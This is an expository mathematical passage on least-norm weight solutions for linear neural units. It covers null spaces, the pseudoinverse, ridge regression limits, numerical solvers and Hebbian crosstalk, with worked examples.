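# Least-Norm Weights for Linear Units: Fitting Exact Input-Output Constraints, and the Implicit Bias of Learning

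## What is a linear unit, and when do its constraints leave a choice of weights?

A linear unit is a model neuron that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It has no threshold or maximum output, so doubling every input doubles the output. Neuroscientists use linear units as a first approximation to a cell that sums the signals arriving at its synapses. Machine-learning researchers study them because nearly every artificial neural network computes the same kind of weighted sum, and because linear units can be analyzed exactly.

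Suppose a linear unit must produce particular outputs for particular inputs. If it has more weights than there are outputs to match, infinitely many sets of weights will usually match them exactly. The least-norm solution is the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. It matters because the most common way of training such a unit arrives at this solution without any explicit requirement to keep the weights small.

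### Patterns, responses and constraints

Take a unit with $N$ inputs. A pattern is one list of $N$ input activities, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, and the unit's response to it is

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_N x_N,$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_N$ are the weights. *Learning in PDP Models*, a handbook chapter on neural-network models of learning, defines a linear unit in the same way: its activation and its output both equal its net input. A constraint is the demand that the unit give one exact response to one pattern.

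With $P$ constraints it is convenient to stack the patterns as the rows of a $P \times N$ matrix $X$, and to collect the required responses in a vector $y$. All the constraints together then read

$$Xw = y.$$

A small example is enough to show most of what matters. The unit has three inputs, and two patterns, $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, must both produce a response of 1. The first constraint is just $w_1 = 1$. The second is $0.8\,w_1 + 0.6\,w_2 = 1$, and putting in $w_1 = 1$ gives $w_2 = 1/3$. Neither constraint involves $w_3$, because the third input is silent in both patterns. So every weight vector of the form

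$$w = (1,\ \tfrac{1}{3},\ t)$$

meets both constraints exactly, whatever number $t$ is. The solutions form a straight line in the three-dimensional space of possible weights.

### Counting the freedom

Three weights and two constraints leave one free dimension. In general, with $N$ weights and $P$ independent patterns, the exact solutions form a flat set of dimension $N - P$. This set is a point when $N = P$, a line when $N - P = 1$, and a plane when $N - P = 2$.

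A change of coordinates shows why. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (Biswas and Fitzgerald, 2020) replaces the $N$ separate weights with the $P$ responses they produce and $N - P$ further numbers that locate the weight vector along directions with no effect on those responses. The constraints fix the first $P$ numbers and leave the others free. In the example, the new coordinates are the response to the first pattern, the response to the second, and $w_3$, and every exact solution has coordinates $(1, 1, t)$.

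Patterns are independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others, and the rank of $X$ is the number of independent rows it has. Suppose we add a third pattern to the example, $(1.8, 0.6, 0)$, which is the sum of the first two. A linear unit that responds with 1 to each of the first two patterns must respond with 2 to the third. If the required response is 2, the new constraint is redundant and the line of solutions stays the same. If it is anything else, no weights satisfy all three constraints. When solutions exist, the number of free dimensions is $N$ minus the rank. If all $P$ patterns are independent, the unit can match any list of required responses.

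The running example is unusual in that its one free dimension corresponds to one free weight. The handbook chapter has a case with four inputs and two patterns, where $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ must give $+1$ and $(-1, -1, -1, 1)$ must give $-1$. Adding and subtracting the two constraints shows that the fourth weight must be 0 and that the first three must sum to 1. The solutions form a plane, as expected with four weights and two independent constraints. None of the first three weights can change alone, since raising one means lowering another. The weights $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0)$ and $(5, -4, 0, 0)$ all work.

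A model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable weights than independent constraints, as modern neural networks usually do. The image classifier ResNet-18, for instance, has about 11 million weights, and researchers often train it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The same imbalance arises in neuroscience. Biswas and Fitzgerald ask which synaptic weights could have produced a neuron's recorded responses. They assume there are no more patterns than weights, because an experiment typically covers few stimulus conditions while a neuron has many possible inputs.

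### Row space and null space

The geometry is easiest to picture as the corner of a room. Weight space in the example has three dimensions, with $w_3$ pointing straight up. Each constraint is a wall: the set of all weight vectors that give the right response to one pattern. Biswas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor formalism for predicting synaptic connections with ensemble modeling or optimization*, point out that each such wall stands perpendicular to its pattern, if one draws the pattern as an arrow in the same space. The two walls meet along a vertical edge, and that edge is the line of exact solutions. (It is an odd-shaped room. The patterns point in similar directions, so the walls meet at about 37 degrees instead of 90.)

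The floor of this room is the row space, which consists of every weight vector that one can build by scaling the two patterns and adding them. The vertical direction is the null space, which Strang (2015), in the linear algebra lecture *Vector Spaces and Subspaces*, describes as the vectors perpendicular to all the rows. Two vectors are perpendicular when their inner product, the sum of their entry-by-entry products, is zero. Since a linear unit's response is the inner product of its weights and the input pattern, moving the weights in a null-space direction doesn't change the response to either pattern, and the responses stay at 1 and 1 all along the edge.

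Every weight vector splits in exactly one way into a part on the floor and a vertical part. For the solutions in the example the split is

$$(1,\ \tfrac13,\ t) = (1,\ \tfrac13,\ 0) + (0,\ 0,\ t).$$

*The Fundamental Theorem of Linear Algebra* (1993) gives the general solution of any solvable linear system as one particular solution in the row space plus any vector in the null space, which is orthogonal to the row space. The row-space part is the same for every solution.

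The right angle has a useful consequence for length. The Euclidean norm of a weight vector, written $\|w\|$, is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. By Pythagoras, the squared norm of a vector is the squared norm of its row-space part plus that of its null-space part. In the example,

$$\|w\|^2 = 1 + \tfrac19 + t^2.$$

So the null-space part adds length without helping to satisfy the constraints, which is mostly why one solution is shorter than all the others.

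### Two matrices with one name

People use the term "correlation matrix" for two different square matrices computed from the same $X$.

The first compares patterns with one another. It is the $P \times P$ matrix $C = XX^T$ (the superscript means that rows and columns swap places), and each entry is the inner product of two patterns. In the example,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

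The ones on the diagonal are the squared lengths of the patterns, and 0.8 is their overlap.

The second compares input channels. It is the $N \times N$ matrix $\tfrac{1}{P} X^T X$, and each entry is the product of two inputs' activities, averaged over the patterns:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} X^T X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.82 & 0.24 & 0 \\ 0.24 & 0.18 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

We call $C$ the correlation matrix and the $N \times N$ matrix the input covariance, though neither name is strictly correct. In statistics, a covariance subtracts each channel's mean first, and a correlation also rescales the entries to lie between $-1$ and $1$.

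The handbook chapter distinguishes the correlation of two units across a set of patterns from the correlation of two patterns across a set of units. Elsewhere, usage varies by field. Biswas and colleagues use "correlation matrix" for the $P \times P$ matrix of pattern overlaps. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), an influential analysis of layered linear networks, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli use "input correlation matrix" for the $N \times N$ matrix of correlations between units, summed over patterns rather than averaged. Later work in the same tradition, such as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), also uses the term for the $N \times N$ matrix. Machine-learning papers often avoid the ambiguity by calling $XX^T$ the Gram matrix or kernel matrix.

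Confusing the two matrices causes errors because the formula for the least-norm solution contains the inverse of $C$, and in the cases of interest only $C$ has an inverse. $C$ is invertible whenever the patterns are independent. The input covariance is never invertible when $P$ is smaller than $N$, because it turns every null-space vector into zero. In the example, its third row and column are all zeros because the third input is always zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches the directions that it does not rotate. The two matrices always have the same nonzero eigenvalues, apart from the averaging factor, which is 2 in the example. There, the eigenvalues of $C$ are 1.8 and 0.2, and those of the input covariance are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.

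### Why the choice matters

The exact solutions respond differently to new patterns, which we want a trained unit to handle as well as its training patterns. Here are three solutions from the example, with their responses to the two training patterns and to two new ones.

| Weights | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ | New: $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ | New: $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, \tfrac13, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
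| $(1, \tfrac13, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.4 |
| $(1, \tfrac13, -3)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | −1 |

All three weight vectors give the same response to the first new pattern because it lies in the row space. It is a weighted sum of the training patterns, so by linearity its response is the same weighted sum of the training responses. The second new pattern activates the third input, about which the training patterns carried no information, so choosing $t$ can produce any response. The farther a new pattern lies from the row space, the more its response depends on an arbitrary choice.

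Generalisation is how well a trained model does on inputs that were not in its training set. An exact fit does not guarantee it. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) notes that it is very easy to make exact fits that fail on new data, for example by also requiring random answers on the test examples. With $N - P$ free dimensions, weights that fit the training set exactly can also be chosen to give wrong responses to as many as $N - P$ further patterns, provided all the patterns together are linearly independent.

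The usual measure of training performance cannot tell the sabotaged solution from a good one. A training loss is a single number for how far the model's responses are from the required ones, most simply half the sum of the squared errors,

$$L(w) = \tfrac12 \|Xw - y\|^2.$$

The loss $L$ is zero everywhere on the solution line. Its curvature is also the same at every exact solution, because the curvature matrix $X^T X$ does not depend on $w$. A popular idea holds that solutions generalise better where the loss curves gently than where it curves sharply, but this cannot help us choose between exact solutions for a linear unit. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* uses this point to argue that something other than curvature must separate the good fits from the bad.

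When the constraints leave a choice of weights, the training procedure determines which solution is reached. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Where it stops on the solution set is not random. In the four-input case from the handbook chapter, a simple error-correcting rule with a small learning rate settles on $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0)$, although $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ also satisfies both constraints. The chapter describes this as a tendency to divide the labour among the inputs that best predict the output.

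Implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, is the modern term for a training method's tendency to reach some exact fits rather than others, even though the training loss does not favour them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, traces this tendency to the algorithm, the starting point, the path taken, and the way the model's parameters encode its weights. Changing any of these can change the solution. The effect is not limited to toy problems. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, recount earlier experiments in which ResNet-18's performance on CIFAR-10 varied noticeably with the variant of gradient descent used to train it.

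Zhao warns against taking the term "bias" to imply good generalisation. In the running example, gradient descent from zero weights ends at $t = 0$. If the process that generated the required responses had a third weight of 2, the correct response to $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$ would be 2, but the trained unit gives 0.8.

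## What is the smallest weight vector that meets the constraints?

In the running example the shortest exact solution is plainly $(1, \tfrac13, 0)$, since any other third weight only adds length. With hundreds of patterns and thousands of weights, nobody could find the solution by inspection, but there is a formula for it. If the patterns are independent, the shortest weight vector that meets every constraint, and its squared length, are

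$$w_* = X^T C^{-1} y, \qquad \|w_*\|^2 = y^T C^{-1} y,$$

where $C = XX^T$ is the correlation matrix. The product $C^{-1}y$ is a list of $P$ coefficients, one per pattern, and multiplying by $X^T$ adds up the patterns in those proportions. For a single pattern $x$ with required response $y$, the formula reduces to $w_* = y\,x / \|x\|^2$, a rescaled copy of the pattern.

If the patterns are independent, $C$ has an inverse. For any list of coefficients $a$, $a^T C a$ equals $\|X^T a\|^2$, the squared length of the sum of the patterns weighted by $a$. Because the patterns are independent, that sum is zero only when every coefficient is zero. So $Ca = 0$ only when $a = 0$, which means that $C$, being square, is invertible.

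### Removing the null-space part

The null-space part of an exact solution adds length and changes no response, so the shortest solution must lie in the row space. Every vector there is a weighted sum of patterns, $w = X^T a$. Putting this into the constraints gives

$$X X^T a = C a = y, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = C^{-1} y.$$

This problem has $P$ equations in $P$ unknowns, rather than the original $N$ unknowns, and only one solution. The squared length of the weight vector is $\|X^T a\|^2 = a^T C a = y^T C^{-1} y$.

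Boyd (2012), in *Least-norm solutions of underdetermined equations*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives a direct check that no other solution is as short. Let $w$ be any exact solution. Since $w$ and $w_*$ produce the same responses, $X(w - w_*) = 0$, and therefore

$$(w - w_*)^T w_* = \big(X(w - w_*)\big)^T C^{-1} y = 0.$$

The difference between the two solutions is perpendicular to $w_*$, so

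$$\|w\|^2 = \|w_*\|^2 + \|w - w_*\|^2.$$

The last term is positive unless $w = w_*$, which proves that the least-norm solution is unique. (*Make the most of what you have* (2025), a work on matrix algorithms, proves the same theorem and remarks that introductory linear algebra classes usually leave it out.)

In the running example, both required responses are 1, and

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.556 \\ 0.556 \end{pmatrix}.$$

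Each coefficient is exactly $5/9$. Adding the patterns in these proportions gives

$$w_* = \tfrac59 (1, 0, 0) + \tfrac59 (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (1, \tfrac13, 0).$$

The weight vector gives a response of 1 to the first pattern and $0.8 + 0.6 \times \tfrac13 = 1$ to the second, as required. Its squared length is $y^T C^{-1} y = \tfrac59 + \tfrac59 = 1.11$, which agrees with $1 + \tfrac19$.

The same method applies to the four-input case from the handbook chapter. Its patterns $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(-1,-1,-1,1)$ each have squared length 4, and their inner product is $-2$. For required responses of $+1$ and $-1$, the coefficients are $\tfrac16$ and $-\tfrac16$, which give the weights $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0)$. The chapter's error-correcting rule settled on these same weights. Their squared length is $\tfrac13$, compared with 1 for $(1,0,0,0)$ and 41 for $(5,-4,0,0)$.

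Boyd's example comes from mechanics. A unit mass starts at rest and is pushed for ten time steps, with the force held constant within each step. At the end it must be one unit away and at rest again. The final position and final velocity are both weighted sums of the ten forces, so there are two constraints and ten unknowns. The least-norm sequence of forces starts at about 0.055 and falls in equal steps to $-0.055$. It changes linearly because it is a weighted sum of the matrix's two rows, which are both linear in time. Every force has the same weight in the final velocity, while the weight in the final position falls by the same amount with each step. Pushing only in the first step and braking only in the last, with a force of $\tfrac19$ each way, would also meet the constraints, but the squared length would be about 0.025 instead of 0.012.

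### Lagrange multipliers

The first derivation relied on knowing about the row space. Calculus leads to the same formula without it. The method of Lagrange multipliers handles a constrained minimisation by adding one new unknown per constraint. With these unknowns collected in a vector $\lambda$, Boyd forms the function

$$\mathcal{L}(w, \lambda) = w^T w + \lambda^T (Xw - y)$$

and sets its derivatives to zero:

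$$2w + X^T \lambda = 0, \qquad Xw - y = 0.$$

The first equation gives $w = -\tfrac12 X^T \lambda$, so the shortest solution must be a weighted sum of patterns. Substituting this into the second gives $\lambda = -2 C^{-1} y$, and hence $w = X^T C^{-1} y$ again. This solution is the minimum, rather than a maximum or saddle point where the derivatives could also be zero, because the squared length is bowl-shaped and the constraints are linear.

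The multipliers also measure how sensitive the smallest squared length is to each required response. The derivative of that squared length with respect to the required responses is $2C^{-1}y$, which equals $-\lambda$. In the running example, both entries of $2C^{-1}y$ are 1.11, so raising one required response from 1 to 1.01 adds about 0.011 to the squared length.

### Starting from perpendicular patterns

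Biswas and colleagues give a longer derivation, which makes it clearer where the inverse comes from. They write it in the tensor notation of relativity theory, but ordinary vectors are enough to follow it.

They begin with orthonormal patterns, meaning patterns of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another. The $P$ fixed responses and the $N - P$ free coordinates, written $\eta_j$, then belong to perpendicular axes of unit length, so

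$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} y_\mu^2 + \sum_{j=P+1}^{N} \eta_j^2.$$

Setting the free coordinates to zero gives the shortest solution, which is the sum of the patterns, each multiplied by its required response. There is no inverse to compute because $C$ is the identity matrix.

Real patterns usually overlap. But because the unit is linear, the required responses also determine its response to any weighted sum of the patterns. Biswas and colleagues therefore choose perpendicular unit vectors in the row space and calculate the "fictitious" responses that the unit would give to them. In the running example, we can use $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The first is the first pattern, so its response is 1. The second is the second pattern minus 0.8 times the first, all divided by 0.6, so its response is $(1 - 0.8)/0.6 = \tfrac13$. The orthonormal result then gives $w_* = (1, \tfrac13, 0)$ and $\|w_*\|^2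 = 1 + \tfrac19$.

What remains is to write the answer in terms of the original patterns. This takes a dual basis: for each pattern, a vector in the row space whose inner product is 1 with that pattern and 0 with all the others. Adding a multiple of a dual vector to the weights changes the response to one pattern and leaves the other constraints alone. The dual vectors in the example are

$$d_1 = (1, -\tfrac43, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, \tfrac53, 0),$$

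and the least-norm solution is $y_1 d_1 + y_2 d_2$, which is again $(1, \tfrac13, 0)$.

The inner products of the dual vectors, $d_1 \cdot d_1 = d_2 \cdot d_2 = 2.78$ and $d_1 \cdot d_2 = -2.22$, are the entries of $C^{-1}$. For any independent patterns, the matrix of overlaps between the dual vectors is the inverse of the matrix of overlaps between the patterns, so expanding $\|\sum_\mu y_\mu d_\mu\|^2$ gives $y^T C^{-1} y$. The dual vectors are the columns of $X^T C^{-1}$, so the factor $C^{-1}$ corrects the orthonormal formula for overlap between the patterns.

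The change of axes also relates the squared length of $w_*$ to the unit's responses. Biswas and colleagues show that this squared length is proportional to the unit's average squared response over all directions in the row space. For inputs of length 1, the average is $\|w_*\|^2 / P$, or about 0.556 in the example.

### Dependent patterns and the pseudoinverse

When the patterns are independent, the matrix $X^T C^{-1}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$, written $X^+$. The weights $X^+y$ produce the responses $y$ because $XX^+$ is the identity. When $P < N$, $X^+$ is not an inverse on the other side, because $X^+X$ removes the null-space part of a weight vector. In the running example, it turns $(1, \tfrac13, t)$ into $(1, \tfrac13, 0)$.

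If one pattern is a weighted sum of others, $C$ has no inverse and the formula breaks down. The pseudoinverse still exists, but it needs a more general definition. Barata and Hussein (2011), in *The Moore-Penrose Pseudoinverse. A Tutorial Review of the Theory*, trace it to E. H. Moore in 1920 and to Roger Penrose, who rediscovered it in 1955. For a real matrix, $X^+$ is the matrix that satisfies

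$$XX^+X = X, \qquad X^+XX^+ = X^+, \qquad XX^+ \text{ and } X^+X \text{ both symmetric.}$$

Only one matrix can do so. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ both satisfy the conditions, and let $M = XB - XA$. Then $M$ is symmetric, and

$$M^2 = (XB - XA)X(B - A) = (X - X)(B - A) = 0.$$

Then $\|Mv\|^2 = v^T M^2 v = 0$ for every vector $v$, so $M = 0$ and $XA = XB$. The same argument on the other side gives $AX = BX$. Therefore $A = AXA = AXB = BXB = B$.

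Adding the redundant third pattern from earlier, $(1.8, 0.6, 0)$, with a required response of 2, leaves the pseudoinverse solution at $(1, \tfrac13, 0)$, but the coefficients are no longer unique. For example, both $\tfrac59, \tfrac59, 0$ and $\tfrac{5}{27}, \tfrac{5}{27}, \tfrac{10}{27}$ give these weights. Barata and Hussein prove that $X^+ = X^T C^+$ for every matrix $X$, so the original formula still works with $C^+$ in place of $C^{-1}$. It gives the coefficients $\tfrac{5}{27}, \tfrac{5}{27}, \tfrac{10}{27}$, which have the smallest norm of all those that produce these weights.

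If the required response to the third pattern is 1 instead, the constraints conflict. The pseudoinverse returns $(\tfrac23, \tfrac29, 0)$, which gives responses of 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33, so each misses its target by a third. No weights achieve a smaller sum of squared errors. The vectors $(\tfrac23, \tfrac29, t)$ all achieve the same sum, and the pseudoinverse returns the shortest.

This holds in general. The second of Penrose's papers on the subject, from 1956, applied the pseudoinverse to what Penrose, in *On best approximate solutions of linear matrix equations*, described as the statistical problem of finding "best" approximate solutions to inconsistent equations. Ben-Israel and Greville (2003), in *Generalized Inverses*, state the result as follows: among all the weight vectors that minimise $\|Xw - y\|$, the vector $X^+y$ is the shortest, and $X^+$ is the only matrix with this property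 for every $y$. They also give a test for conflict. The constraints have an exact solution if and only if $XX^+y = y$, and every exact solution then has the form

$$w = X^+ y + (I - X^+X)z$$

for some vector $z$. The second term is an arbitrary vector in the null space.

### The limit of ridge regression

Ridge regression does not insist on an exact fit. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared length of the weights,

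$$\|Xw - y\|^2 + \mu \|w\|^2, \qquad \mu > 0.$$

Applied mathematicians call the same method Tikhonov regularisation. Setting the derivative to zero gives the first of two equivalent formulas for the minimum:

$$w_\mu = (X^T X + \mu I)^{-1} X^T y = X^T (C + \mu I)^{-1} y.$$

Multiplying both sides of the identity $(X^TX + \mu I)X^T = X^T(XX^T + \mu I)$ by the inverses of the two matrices in parentheses gives the second formula. Both inverses exist for any positive $\mu$, even if the patterns are dependent. The second formula usually takes less computation when $P$ is smaller than $N$, since it involves a $P \times P$ matrix. If the patterns are independent, letting $\mu$ go to zero in this formula gives the least-norm solution.

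In the running example, $w_\mu = (1.8, 0.6, 0)/(1.8 + \mu)$.

| Penalty $\mu$ | Weights | Response to each pattern | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(0.643, 0.214, 0)$ | 0.643 | 0.459 |
| 0.1 | $(0.947, 0.316, 0)$ | 0.947 | 0.997 |
| 0.01 | $(0.994, 0.331, 0)$ | 0.994 | 1.099 |
| limit as $\mu \to 0$ | $(1, 0.333, 0)$ | 1 | 1.111 |

The third weight is zero for every positive $\mu$, not just in the limit, because $w_\mu$ is always a weighted sum of patterns. A null-space component would increase the penalty without changing the responses. The limit is therefore needed only to make the responses exact, since any positive penalty already rules out the null-space component that distinguishes one exact solution from another.

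Barata and Hussein prove that the limit equals $X^+y$ for every matrix $X$, and use this to show that a pseudoinverse always exists. Ridge regression therefore tends to the shortest least-squares solution even when the patterns are dependent and the constraints conflict. Ben-Israel and Greville describe ridge regression as merging two problems into one. The first is to minimise the error, and the second is to find the shortest of the minimisers. When $\mu$ is tiny, even a small increase in error outweighs any reduction in length, so the penalty affects only the choice between weight vectors that fit equally well.

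They also give a bound on how fast the limit arrives:

$$\|X^+ - (X^TX + \mu I)^{-1}X^T\| \le \mu \|X^+\|^3,$$

where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For the running example $\|X^+\|$ is 2.24, so with $\mu = 0.01$ the weights can be wrong by at most 0.16. The actual error is about 0.006. The bound has to cover every possible list of required responses, and $(1, 1)$ is an easy one.

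### Other costs and other reference points

Nothing so far justifies measuring the size of the weights by their ordinary length. A more general quadratic cost is $w^T Q w$, where $Q$ is symmetric and the cost is positive for every nonzero $w$. Ordinary squared length is the case $Q = I$. Biswas and colleagues suggest, for example, that a neuron may receive inputs from several cell populations and that strong synapses may cost more from some populations than from others.

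A change of variables reduces the new problem to the old one. Let $v = Q^{1/2}w$, where $Q^{1/2}$ is the symmetric square root of $Q$ with positive eigenvalues. The cost becomes $\|v\|^2$, and the constraints become $XQ^{-1/2}v = y$. Applying the least-norm formula to $v$ and changing back gives

$$w_Q = Q^{-1}X^T (XQ^{-1}X^T)^{-1} y,$$

with minimum cost $y^T (XQ^{-1}X^T)^{-1} y$. The tensor derivation reaches the same result by keeping the vectors and changing the rule for inner products.

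Suppose that the square of the first weight in the four-input case counts four times as much as the others, so that $Q$ has 4, 1, 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The solution with the smallest weighted squared norm changes from $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0)$ to $(\tfrac19, \tfrac49, \tfrac49, 0)$. Its weighted squared norm is $\tfrac49$, compared with $\tfrac23$ for the equal split. Halving the first input in every pattern, perhaps by measuring it in different units, has the same effect, because the first weight must then double to contribute the same amount to the output. The least-norm solution therefore depends on the scale of each input.

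In the running example, every diagonal $Q$ gives the same solution, because the first two weights are fixed and the objective is smallest when the third is zero. An objective that couples weights can change the third weight. For example, $\|w\|^2 + (w_1 - w_3)^2$ penalises a difference between the first and third weights. The part that depends on $t$ is $t^2 + (1 - t)^2$, which is smallest at $t = \tfrac12$. The response to the new pattern $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$ is then 1.1, compared with 0.8 for the least-norm solution.

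One can also look for the exact solution nearest to some reference weights $w_0$ instead of the one nearest to zero. Let $v = w - w_0$. The reference weights already produce the responses $Xw_0$, so $v$ only has to make up the shortfall, $Xv = y - Xw_0$. The shortest such $v$ gives

$$w = w_0 + X^T C^{-1}(y - Xw_0).$$

For instance, the reference weights $w_0 = (2, 0, 2)$ give responses of 2 and 1.6, where both should be 1. Adding the correction $(-1, \tfrac13, 0)$ gives $(1, \tfrac13, 2)$. The correction lies in the row space, so it leaves the null-space part of $w_0$ unchanged.

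The two generalisations combine. The exact solution that minimises $(w - w_0)^T Q (w - w_0)$ is

$$w = w_0 + Q^{-1}X^T (XQ^{-1}X^T)^{-1}(y - Xw_0).$$

Biswas and colleagues propose using measured synaptic connections as the reference point. They also note that the expected squared error on new inputs is a quadratic function of the weights, with the input covariance as its matrix and a minimum that is generally not at zero. All these formulas assume that each constraint is an equation, so they would have to be extended to handle a unit with a threshold, whose silent responses impose only inequalities.

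### Computing the solution

Good software solves $Ca = y$ for the coefficients instead of calculating the inverse in the formula, because this takes less work than finding $C^{-1}$ and then multiplying. Even forming $C$ can make the answer less accurate, because the computer rounds every number it stores.

The condition number of a matrix measures how strongly relative errors in the data can affect the answer. For $X$ with independent patterns, it is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which $X^T$ stretches a vector. *Numerical Linear Algebra* (2024), a set of lecture notes, points out that multiplying a matrix by its transpose squares the condition number and can lose information. In the running example, the condition number rises only from 3 to 9, which is harmless. But if $X$ has a condition number of $10^8$, $C$ has one of $10^{16}$, about the limit of standard double-precision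 arithmetic.

Ben-Israel and Greville give a small example of the loss, restated here in terms of patterns. The patterns $(1, \varepsilon, 0)$ and $(1, 0, \varepsilon)$ are independent for any nonzero $\varepsilon$. Their correlation matrix has $1 + \varepsilon^2$ on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. If $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, double-precision arithmetic can store both patterns but rounds $1 + 10^{-18}$ to 1. All four entries of the computed matrix are then 1, so it has no inverse. If the two patterns require different responses, those requirements now look contradictory, even though the unit could meet both.

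The standard remedy for independent patterns is the QR factorisation. It writes $X^T$ as the product of an $N \times P$ matrix with orthonormal columns and a $P \times P$ matrix $R$ with zeros below the diagonal. The first factor usually has the letter $Q$, but that letter already stands for the cost matrix here, so let $X^T = BR$. Substituting this into the least-norm formula gives

$$w_* = B\,(R^T)^{-1} y.$$

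We don't need to invert $R^T$ either. Because it is triangular, we can solve $R^T u = y$ for one entry of $u$ at a time, then compute $w_* = Bu$. In the running example, the equations are $u_1 = 1$ and $0.8u_1 + 0.6u_2 = 1$, so $u_2 = \tfrac13$. The entries of $u$ are the fictitious responses in the derivation by Biswas and colleagues, and the columns of $B$ are the perpendicular axes. QR factorisation carries out the same change of coordinates numerically.

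A variant, the seminormal equations method, saves memory by keeping only $R$. It solves $R^TRa = y$ for the pattern coefficients and then computes $X^Ta$. Demmel and Higham (1993), in *Improved error bounds for underdetermined system solvers*, report that the relative error bound for both methods is proportional to the condition number of $X$, not its square.

Dependent patterns require the singular value decomposition, which factors $X$ as $U \Sigma V^T$. $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns, and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, the singular values, are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $C$. The pseudoinverse is $V \Sigma^+ U^T$, where $\Sigma^+$ contains the reciprocals of the nonzero singular values and leaves the zeros unchanged. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) recommends QR for most full-rank problems because it is stable and requires much less computation.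 It recommends the singular value decomposition for matrices that are rank-deficient or close to it.

When patterns are close to dependent, a person has to decide whether to treat them as dependent. Suppose the third pattern in the conflicting example is $(1.8, 0.6, 0.01)$ instead of $(1.8, 0.6, 0)$, with the required response still 1. The three patterns are now independent, so an exact solution exists, but it is $(1, \tfrac13, -100)$. Changing one input by 0.01 has changed one weight from 0 to $-100$. If the 0.01 is a measurement error, this solution is useless. The Netlib guide to LAPACK, a widely used linear algebra library, describes routines that treat every singular value below a chosen fraction of the largest one as exactly zero. With a threshold of 1%, such a routine would return roughly $(0.67, 0.22, 0)$ and accept errors of about a third in the responses.

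Not every solver returns the least-norm solution. Given fewer equations than unknowns, MATLAB's backslash operator computes a solution with at most $P$ nonzero weights, such as $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ in the four-input case. To get the least-norm solution, $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0)$, one can compute the pseudoinverse with `pinv` and multiply it by $y$.

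## What does the inverse correlation matrix do when input patterns overlap?

If we drop $C^{-1}$ from the formula for the least-norm solution, what remains is $w = X^T y$, one of the oldest learning rules for neural networks. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a synapse strengthens when the cell on its input side repeatedly helps to fire the cell on its output side. Hagan, Demuth and colleagues, in *Neural Network Design*, turn this into a rule for training linear units: for each pattern, add to each weight the product of its input and the required response. Starting from zero weights, one pass through the patterns gives

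$$w_{\text{Hebb}} = y_1 x^{(1)} + y_2 x^{(2)} + \dots + y_P x^{(P)} = X^T y,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th pattern. The unit's responses are then $XX^Ty = Cy$. If the patterns are orthonormal, $C$ is the identity matrix and the Hebb rule is exact.

In the running example the rule gives the weights $(1.8, 0.6, 0)$, and the response to each pattern is 1.8 instead of 1. Each pattern contributes the correct 1 to its own response, but the other pattern adds 0.8 because the two overlap by that amount. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, called this crosstalk.

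The factor $C^{-1}$ removes crosstalk by changing how much of each pattern goes into the weights. In the example, it lowers both coefficients from 1 to $\tfrac59$, so each response is $\tfrac59 + 0.8 \times \tfrac59 = 1$.

Here we could also have divided the Hebb weights by 1.8, but that only works because the two required responses are equal. Suppose that the first pattern must give 1 and the second 0. The Hebb rule gives the second pattern a coefficient of zero, so its weights are $(1, 0, 0)$ and the responses are 1 and 0.8, which no rescaling can correct. The correct weights are the dual vector $(1, -\tfrac43, 0)$ from earlier, whose coefficients are 2.78 and $-2.22$. The second pattern's large negative coefficient cancels the first pattern's contribution to the second response.

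Crosstalk can also make outputs too small. Hagan and colleagues train a unit to output $-1$ for an orange, $(1, -1, -1)$, and $+1$ for an apple, $(1, 1, -1)$. After they scale both patterns to length 1, the overlap is $\tfrac13$, and the Hebb rule produces $-0.67$ and $0.67$. The pseudoinverse gives a nonzero weight only to the second feature, where the fruits differ, and both outputs are exact.

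*A spectral approach to Hebbian-like neural networks* describes the correction in another way. *A spectral approach to Hebbian-like neural networks* (2024) treats the rule with $C^{-1}$ as a Hebb rule for patterns that $C^{-1/2}$ has already made orthogonal. For a single linear unit, the required responses need the same treatment:

$$w_* = (C^{-1/2}X)^T (C^{-1/2}y).$$

### From correlation memories to Hopfield networks

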